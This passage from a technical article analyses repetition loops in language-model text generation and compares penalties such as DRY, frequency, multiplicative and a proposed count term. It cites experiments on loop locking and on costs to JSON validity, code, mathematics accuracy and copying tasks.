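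An independent experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) forced models to write 16,000 tokens of fiction by disabling the token that ends a text. They then added a rule that always kept at least two candidates, which makes a lock impossible. At temperature 1, the rule lowered the share of outputs that ended in a loop only from 95% to 88% with top-p, and not at all with min-p. Roush and colleagues explain that a second candidate with a probability of one in a million is practically never chosen.

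At temperature 2, a token that was a million times less likely than the top token becomes only a thousand times less likely. The same two-candidate rule, combined with top-nσ, a truncation method that keeps tokens whose logits are within a set number of standard deviations of the highest, then cut looping from 75% to 2%. Keeping a token that would end the loop available therefore helps only if the model has a realistic chance of sampling it.

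Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, derives how that chance depends on temperature. If $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in a copy between the logit of the loop's token and that of its strongest rival, the chance of leaving during that copy at a low temperature is roughly

$$e^{-\Delta/\tau}$$

In loops that the smallest GPT-2 produced under greedy decoding, the median gap grew from 0.36 in the second copy to 2.33 in the sixth. Farid estimates that the gap typically levels off at about 4.2. At that gap, the formula gives a 1.5% chance of leaving the loop per copy at temperature 1, but only 0.02% at temperature 0.5.

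If the gap levels off, pure sampling will eventually leave every loop. This fits the earlier proof by Welleck and colleagues that text from pure sampling is certain to end if the model's hidden states are bounded. But the estimate of 4.2 comes from runs of 320 tokens, or about 14 copies of a typical unit. In Chen and Wang's longer tests, most models' preference for the loop was still rising slowly towards the end.

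Farid also compared four Pythia models trained on the same data. The temperature at which a loop had an even chance of surviving 16 more copies rose from 0.43 in the model with 70 million parameters to 0.64 in the one with a billion. Earlier tests on other models mostly found less looping in larger ones. Both results can be true if larger models enter loops less often but are less likely to leave them.

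### Penalties with and without a ceiling

Suppose a penalty subtracts $d$ from the logit of the loop's token before truncation. It may also lower the scores of rivals that have already appeared, so only unused tokens are sure to keep their scores. Let $r$ be the total probability, before the penalty, of all tokens that are not yet in the context. Under top-p, a position is certain to lock if

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}-d\ge\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

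and cannot lock if

$$\ln\frac{q}{r}-d<\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first condition implies that a bounded penalty only raises the probability at which a lock is certain. With top-p at 0.9, a maximum penalty of 1 raises this threshold from 0.9 to 0.961, a maximum of 2 raises it to 0.985, and a maximum of 3 raises it to 0.9945. If self-reinforcement pushes the probability of the loop's token above the threshold, the position still locks.

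The second condition shows when a growing penalty guarantees an exit. Suppose $q=0.999$ and $r=0.0001$. The position can't lock once $d$ exceeds $\ln 9990-\ln 9\approx7.01$. A frequency penalty of 0.5 that counts the whole text passes this value after 15 copies if the token occurs once per copy. As the penalty keeps growing, the probability of the loop's token falls towards zero and the loop is certain to end, provided that unused tokens keep at least some fixed share of the probability. If $r$ also fell towards zero, the penalty needed would keep rising, and a growing penalty might never reach it.

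The table shows the results of this test for the common penalties, each combined with top-p at 0.9. The last column gives the share of units that stayed locked, from the lowest to the highest of the eleven models.

| Penalty | Size as the loop continues | Units still locked |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 71–100% |
| Presence, 1.0 | Fixed | 19–100% |
| Frequency, 0.5, last 64 tokens | Grows until the window is full | 15–99% |
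| Multiplicative, 1.1, last 64 tokens | Limited by the size of the logit | 7–99% |
| Frequency, whole text | Grows with every copy | 0% |
| DRY, last 4,096 tokens | Grows fast, but breakers can cap it | 0–2% |

The low figures for the three bounded penalties all come from Gemma-2-2B. In the other ten models, the presence penalty left at least 77% of units locked and the windowed frequency penalty at least 56%. A stronger multiplicative penalty left at most 35% locked in any model, so a bounded penalty can work if its ceiling is high enough.

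Strictly speaking, every penalty in use is bounded, because no program looks back further than the model's context. A penalty's ability to break a loop depends on whether it can outgrow the model's preference for the loop before the context window fills up.

The lock test is also a poor guide to how many loops a penalty prevents. The multiplicative penalty of 1.1 left 98% of the planted units locked in Qwen3-4B, but it reduced loops in 500 ordinary outputs from 78 to 24. It probably acts early, when the repeated token is only slightly more probable than the alternatives. Conversely, a frequency penalty of 0.1 guarantees an exit from a loop but does not stop loops from starting. Over 4,096 tokens, it cut the number of Llama-3.1-8B outputs that looped to the limit from 54 to 7, but the number with a loop of any length rose from 58 to 85.

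### DRY's blind spot

DRY's penalty grows exponentially with the length of the match, so it should outgrow any loop, but every sequence breaker, such as a colon or line break, restarts the match. If the longest run of tokens without a breaker in the loop's unit has $g$ tokens, the match can never be longer than $g-1$. With the usual settings, the penalty is therefore at most

$$0.8\times1.75^{\,g-3}\qquad\text{for } g\ge3$$

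and zero for shorter runs. Suppose a model repeats the line "Status: ready" and the tokens are "Status", the colon, "ready" and the line break. Every run between breakers has one token, so DRY never penalises this loop, even after a thousand copies.

| Longest run without a breaker | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.45 | 4.29 | 7.50 | 13.1 |

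Chen and Wang tested the effect of breakers by taking the first 24 tokens of 40 sentences per model and inserting a colon at regular intervals. Among units that locked under top-p alone, all 387 stayed locked under DRY when a colon followed every second token. The share that stayed locked fell to 94% with a colon after every fourth token, 61% (249 of 407) after every sixth, and 0.2% (1 of 415) after every eighth. When they inserted semicolons, which are not breakers, DRY unlocked all 2,843 units, so the extra punctuation itself does not explain the result.

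The same boundary appeared in ordinary generation. Without DRY, 1,780 outputs from three models contained 233 loops, of which 123 had a run of at least eight tokens or no breaker at all, and 110 had runs of seven tokens or fewer. DRY eliminated all 123, but the outputs still contained 109 short-run loops. That number hardly changed partly because some outputs that DRY steered away from one loop fell into another with shorter runs. On three further models, all 90 loops that appeared with DRY also had runs of seven tokens or fewer.

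These results may explain some of the loops that remain in larger models when DRY is used. Weidmann and colleagues report that DRY roughly halved the loop rate in models with 70 and 120 billion parameters. In Roush and colleagues' forced stories, it reduced looping at temperature 1 from 95–100% to 27–38%. Neither result shows how many of the remaining loops were full of breakers, though dialogue-heavy fiction would contain many quotation marks.

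Removing the breakers is a poor repair. In Chen and Wang's tests, it eliminated the loops but roughly halved the share of valid JSON.

### Counting copies instead of measuring the match

To close the blind spot, Chen and Wang propose a count term. For each candidate token $v$, it counts the earlier places where the same 24 tokens as now came before $v$. It ignores breakers when it compares the passages, and it can penalise the breakers themselves. If the count $c(v)$ is at least 2, the candidate's logit falls by

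$$0.8\times3^{\,c(v)-2}$$

| Count | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 0 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 7.2 | 21.6 | 64.8 |

In a loop with a 12-token unit, the 24 matching tokens take up two copies, so the count is at least the number of copies minus two. The largest penalty needed to rule out a lock at any position in the eleven models was 37.6. The count term exceeds this after eight copies of the unit, whereas a frequency penalty of 0.5 over the whole text would need 76 copies if the token occurred once per copy. The count term is also limited to a window, here 4,096 tokens, which with these settings is long enough for units of up to 678 tokens.

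The researchers tested the term both as an addition to DRY, a combination they call DRY-C, and as a replacement for DRY's penalty on match length. Under each setting, five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters wrote 360 structured outputs each, or 1,800 per setting.

| Setting | Outputs with a loop | Outputs that looped to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Default sampling | 348 | 319 |
| With DRY | 167 | 150 |
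| With DRY-C | 34 | 0 |
| With the count term alone | 92 | 1 |

Most of the loops that remained under DRY-C were short. The median loop ended after six copies in Qwen3-4B and five in Llama-3.1-8B, and the detector requires at least five. The share of all tokens inside loops fell from 6.9% with DRY to 0.2% with DRY-C in Qwen3-4B, and from 9.5% to 0.1% in Llama-3.1-8B. With the exponentially growing penalty, 8 of Qwen3-4B's outputs contained a loop. When the penalty grew by a fixed amount per count instead, 23 did, and one ran to the limit. DRY-C prevents more loops than the count term alone, but DRY's length penalty also lowers accuracy on mathematics problems.

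The count term acts only after 24 identical tokens, so small changes between copies can avoid it. When DRY-C replaced DRY, the share of Qwen3-4B's outputs that had no exact loop but consisted mostly of nearly identical lines rose from 8.9% to 12.2%. Exact loops fell by more, so the share of outputs with either kind of repetition still dropped from 21.1% to 14.4%.

All these proofs and counts concern verbatim loops in open models. The only model above 9 billion parameters that Chen and Wang tested, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, looped in 9 of 200 outputs with its recommended settings, and in 4 with DRY. A reasoning model can also get stuck without repeating itself exactly. Farid gave 18 school mathematics problems to a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, at a temperature of 0.2. None of its answers contained an exact loop, but in 13 it kept returning to the same step in slightly different words until it reached the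 token limit.

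## What suppressing repetition costs in coherence and accuracy

Good text often repeats itself. A story reuses its characters' names, a proof restates its variables, a list begins every line with the same mark, and a program calls the same function dozens of times. A penalty that doesn't distinguish this reuse from a loop shifts probability from the right token to its alternatives. The harm depends on whether any of those alternatives would also be correct. An essay can use "however" when "but" is penalized, whereas a closing bracket or the name of the person speaking has no correct substitute.

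*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* gives examples of errors under a multiplicative penalty of 1.3. The stock refusal "I cannot help with that" became "I cannot help with thus". When asked for a long program in Rust, Gemma 4 E4B used the real command "writeln!" but later replaced it with "writable!", which does not exist. Only 8 of its 30 programs passed the researchers' check, compared with all 30 at a penalty of 1.15 or with no penalty.

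The larger 31B model passed all 30 even with a penalty of 1.3. The researchers suspect that it scores the correct commands above the alternatives by a wider margin, but they did not measure this, and the test used a single prompt. A mild penalty of 1.15 also helped the 26B model bring 29 of 48 long factual lists to a natural end, compared with 14 without a penalty.

### JSON and code

The cost is clear in formats such as JSON, because a program can check whether the output is valid. Hollows had a 7-billion-parameter coding model write a complete object for each of 200 real schemas, which specify the fields an object must contain.

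| Multiplicative penalty | Valid JSON |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| 1.1 | 95.5% |
| 1.3 | 23% |

Most of the objects that survived at 1.3 came from nearly empty schemas, which need few brackets and commas.

The earlier condition for when this penalty changes the greedy choice helps explain the sudden drop. A used token with logit $z$ falls below an unused token if its lead is smaller than $z(1-1/\theta)$. In this model, the top token's logit is typically about 25. At $\theta = 1.1$, a used bracket needs a lead of about 2.3 to stay on top, so it must be about ten times as probable as the runner-up before the penalty. At $\theta = 1.3$, it needs a lead of 5.7, or about 300 times the probability.

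Errors also accumulate, because one wrong delimiter can make the whole object invalid. If an object needs 50 delimiters and each has a 99.9% chance of being correct, 95% of objects are valid. If that chance drops to 97%, only 22% of objects are valid.

Hollows found similar drops in two other programs, to 24% in vLLM and 29% in llama.cpp. With llama.cpp's default window of 64 tokens, validity fell further, to 12%, even though a short window penalises fewer tokens. Brackets and quotation marks recur so often that they are nearly always in the window, while many competing tokens have dropped out of it and regained their full scores.

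A penalty that is safe for JSON may still harm code. At a penalty of 1.1, the same model solved 47% of the 164 programming problems in the HumanEval test, down from 59% without a penalty.

Loops also make JSON invalid, because a model stuck in one never closes the object's brackets. In Chen and Wang's tests on prompts that often caused loops, a multiplicative penalty of 1.1 over the last 4,096 tokens raised the number of valid JSON outputs from 12 to 23 out of 45 in Qwen3-4B and from 6 to 16 in Llama-3.1-8B. A frequency penalty of 0.1 over the same window lowered Llama's number from 6 to 2, and the share of requested list items it produced fell from 66% to 43%. So a mild penalty can help overall if the model loops often, but it mostly does harm if the model would have finished correctly anyway.

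### Early evidence from conversations

Chatbots of the late 2010s repeated themselves so often that suppressing repetition improved nearly every aspect of their conversation. *What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) tested 28 versions of a small chatbot. More than 100 crowdworkers chatted with each version for six turns and rated it on eight qualities, including how fluent and engaging it was and whether it made sense.

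With beam search, the chatbot mostly repeated phrases from its own earlier replies. Lowering the scores of word pairs it had already used improved all eight ratings. People preferred a penalty strong enough to reduce repetition below the level in human conversations. Replies in this kind of chat are short and contain no lists, code or calculations, so a strong penalty could do little damage.

The penalty on repeated word pairs also made the chatbot ask fewer questions than intended. See and colleagues had trained it to ask questions at a chosen rate, and the highest setting should have put one in every reply. Only 80% of replies contained a question, because the penalty discouraged pairs such as "do you" and "what is". When they applied the penalty only to rank finished candidate replies, the rate rose to 99.5%, with slightly more repetition.

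### The DRY trial

DRY is meant to spare most of this ordinary reuse by penalising only tokens that would continue an earlier passage. Weidmann invented the method in 2024 and published a controlled trial with colleagues in August 2026. They generated 16,566 texts of up to 256 tokens with three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The prompts covered nine kinds of task, from long dialogues to tables and exact quotations.

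The trial included a placebo that intervened as often as DRY but on random tokens. If any disturbance of the scores were enough to break up repetition, the placebo would have worked too. The table shows the suffix-extension rate (the share of steps that extend an earlier match of at least four tokens), distinct-4, and MAUVE, which here measures similarity to human-written Wikipedia text.

| Method | Suffix-extension rate | Distinct-4 | MAUVE |
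|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.124 | 0.958 | 0.077 |
| Placebo | 0.121 | 0.957 | 0.085 |
| Presence penalty | 0.112 | 0.959 | 0.086 |
| Frequency penalty | 0.097 | 0.967 | 0.062 |
| Multiplicative penalty | 0.083 | 0.969 | 0.089 |
| DRY | 0.065 | 0.975 | 0.095 |
| Ban on repeated 4-grams | 0.043 | 0.986 | 0.068 |

DRY lowered the rate by 47%, while the placebo made almost no difference, so DRY's effect comes from matching earlier passages. Its advantage over the multiplicative penalty is less certain. On the Llama model, the two rates were close, at 0.086 and 0.093. The measure also favours DRY because it counts the same event that DRY penalises. The researchers set the presence and frequency penalties to 0.5, although they had considered values up to 1.5, so stronger settings might have come closer to DRY's rate.

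Three crowdworkers also compared each of 600 pairs of outputs from the 7-billion-parameter model, without knowing which method had produced which text.

| Comparison | DRY better | Tie | DRY worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding loops, against no penalty | 48% | 45% | 7% |
| Preserving format, against a multiplicative penalty of 1.15 | 64% | 28% | 8% |

DRY and no penalty were about equal on fluency and formatting. Some crowdworkers commented that the multiplicative penalty "broke bulleted lists" or "failed to use the correct speaker names".

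DRY's sequence breakers, the characters at which its matching restarts, account for much of its success with formatting. On prompts that asked for tables and scripts, DRY penalised a structurally necessary token at 1.2% of steps with breakers and 28.4% without them, and removing them reduced repetition only slightly. But breakers also make DRY miss loops made of short lines, so no setting both fully protects formats and catches every loop.

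The human study is good evidence that DRY's outputs look better, but the judges did not check whether the content was correct. Later results disagree about correctness.

### Why diversity scores reward nonsense

A list of 200 words picked at random from a dictionary will almost certainly have a distinct-4 of 1, the best possible score. Human writing scores slightly lower because it reuses names and set phrases. A rise in distinct-4 may therefore mean that a model has stopped looping or that it has started to avoid words it needs.

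The ban on repeated 4-grams had the highest distinct-4 in the DRY trial but the lowest accuracy in a separate test on a 70-billion-parameter model. The tuning probably made its accuracy worse. Weidmann and colleagues tuned each method for the lowest suffix-extension rate that kept distinct-4 above 0.940. Neither criterion measures whether the text makes sense, so among bans on sequences of 4, 5, 6 or 8 tokens, this tuning will normally favour the strictest, the 4-gram ban. A ban on 8-grams would have allowed more repetition, but also more of the phrases the model needed.

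MAUVE compares whole texts and should be less likely to give misleading scores, but its values in this trial are too noisy to support many conclusions. The placebo scored 0.008 higher than no penalty, a larger gap than DRY's 0.006 lead over the multiplicative penalty. The prompts also asked for stories, dialogues and tables, which differ from Wikipedia articles even when they are well written.

See and colleagues ran into the same problem when they raised the scores of rare words to make their chatbot less bland. When a user said they were studying law, the ordinary chatbot replied that this sounded like fun. With a weight of 7 on rare words, it answered, "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test". At a weight of 10, it produced fragments of no particular language. A weight of 4 gave the most engaging conversations, but people rated them lower for fluency and sense than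 conversations without the added weight. When people judged only which of two chatbots was more interesting, a weight of 6 beat the version without the weight in 84% of comparisons, against 76% for a weight of 4. Choosing the weight by interest alone would therefore have made the conversation worse.

Randomness involves a similar trade-off. Chen and Wang compared each model's recommended settings with sampling at temperature 1 without truncation, on prompts that asked for a given number of items.

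| Model and sampling | Duplicates among the items | Requested items produced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, recommended | 23.0% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, temperature 1, no truncation | 8.9% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, recommended | 28.1% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, temperature 1, no truncation | 18.5% | 40.1% |

Both models produced fewer duplicates. But Llama also completed much less of the task, and the share of its outputs with at least 90% of the requested items dropped from 53% to 23%. Qwen completed somewhat more, perhaps because loops had originally spoiled more of its outputs than Llama's. These counts include incorrect items as long as they are distinct, so they may still overstate how well the more random setting performed.

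### Does DRY make models worse at mathematics?

Weidmann and colleagues tested whether suppressing repetition affects the abilities of a compressed version of Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They used MT-Bench, which grades answers in short conversations on a scale up to 10; MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects; and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

| Method | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K |
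|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.95 | 79.2% | 92.1% |
| DRY | 8.97 | 79.1% | 92.0% |
| Multiplicative penalty | 8.61 | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| Ban on repeated n-grams | 8.12 | 71.4% | 81.2% |

They concluded that DRY is safe to leave on in general-purpose chat. Two months later, Chen and Wang tested models on GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of 500 harder competition problems, and reported large losses in smaller models. They also tested their count term in place of DRY.

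| Model and test | Accuracy without a penalty | Change with DRY | Change with the count term alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 94.4% | −2.5 points | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 83.0% | −14.2 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 83.4% | −5.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 50.2% | −11.4 | −1.0 |

All four changes with the count term are small enough to be chance. DRY causes losses because its penalty grows with the length of the repeated sequence, and derivations copy expressions from one line to the next.

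Suppose a model is copying a formula and gives the correct next token a probability of 0.99 and a single wrong token 0.01. After five matching tokens, DRY subtracts 4.29 from the correct token's logit, and its probability falls to 0.58. After six, DRY subtracts 7.50, and the probability falls to 0.05. Plus signs, equals signs and parentheses are not breakers, so the match keeps growing as the model copies the formula. In one case, Qwen3-4B correctly derived $(a+5)(b+2)$ and then gave $(a+5)(a+2)$ as its final answer.

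Of the 85 MATH-500 problems that Qwen3-4B lost with DRY, 58 were still unfinished at the 8,192-token limit, so a higher limit might have recovered some of them. Llama's lost answers were mostly finished but wrong.

*Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) penalises redundant text during reinforcement learning. It reports that too strict a threshold probably punishes valid steps, because mathematical reasoning has to restate variables and reuse words such as "therefore".

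The two DRY tests differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement:

- **Look-back.** The DRY trial searched the last 1,024 tokens for matches, while Chen and Wang searched 4,096. When they switched to 1,024, Qwen3-4B regained 5.0 points on MATH-500 but was still 9.2 points below its score without DRY. Llama regained only 0.8, which could be chance.
- **Length and difficulty.** Longer derivations contain more expressions to copy, and both small models lost more on MATH-500 than on GSM8K. The DRY trial used only the easier test. But Llama-3.1-8B lost 5.1 points even there, so harder problems cannot be the whole explanation.
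- **Size.** A larger model may prefer the correct token by a wider margin, in which case the same subtraction changes fewer choices. This would match the Rust test, where the 31B model was unaffected by a penalty that ruined the smaller model's code.

If the trial used all 1,319 GSM8K problems, chance could make a true loss of one or two points in the 70B model look like the reported 0.1, but a loss of five points would be very unlikely to look that small.

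Model size seems the most likely explanation for the rest, but no one has tested this directly. Doing so would mean running small and large models from the same family on both tests, with the same look-back, sampling settings and token limit. Until someone does this, the 70B result is a weak reason to leave DRY on for a small model doing mathematics.

Penalties based on matches do not always lower accuracy. Ginart and colleagues tested their LZ penalty on two reasoning models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, using hard science questions and AIME problems. They ran the tests with up to 24,000 tokens per answer and at temperatures from 0 to 1. The LZ penalty nearly eliminated loops without lowering the scores. With the multiplicative penalty, up to about 4% of answers still looped at low temperatures, and the frequency penalty failed badly even at low settings.

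The LZ penalty may have done less harm than DRY because its adjustments are smaller. It can shift one candidate relative to another by at most about 2.7 logits, and DRY exceeds that once five tokens match. A model that is nearly certain of the next symbol in a formula can therefore still produce it under the LZ penalty but not under DRY.

### When the task is to copy

DRY does the most damage when a user explicitly asks for repetition. In Chen and Wang's twelve copying tasks, it cut the share of attempts with the required number of copies from 95% to 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 91% to 12% in Qwen3-4B.

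With DRY, Qwen succeeded only at writing songs with a repeated chorus, which it still managed in 75% of attempts. DRY doesn't penalize the short lines of a chorus for the same reason it doesn't penalize loops of short lines.

Replacing DRY with the count term recovered about half the loss. On a stricter set of 16 tasks with 160 attempts per model, Qwen succeeded 126 times without a penalty, 29 times with DRY and 76 times with the count term. Llama succeeded 120, 17 and 62 times. The count term did worse than DRY on blocks of short lines, because it also counts copies across line breaks.

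Chen and Wang also tested tasks in which copying was a small part of a larger job. Ten tasks asked for a table or data file in which every record had to contain the same note of more than 25 tokens. They scored the outputs from 0 to 100% by how many complete records were correct. Without a penalty, Qwen scored 38% and Llama 25%. With DRY, both scored zero on every task. The models put extra spaces into later copies of the note, which broke the match and avoided the penalty but made the records wrong. The count term hardly helped, with scores of 5.5% and 3.6%, because the notes were long enough to trigger it from the third copy.

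When a model is asked to copy a passage from its prompt exactly, it should extend a match at almost every step, so a lower suffix-extension rate can mean that it failed to copy the text. The DRY trial included prompts of this kind, and Weidmann and colleagues reported DRY's lower rate on them as an improvement.
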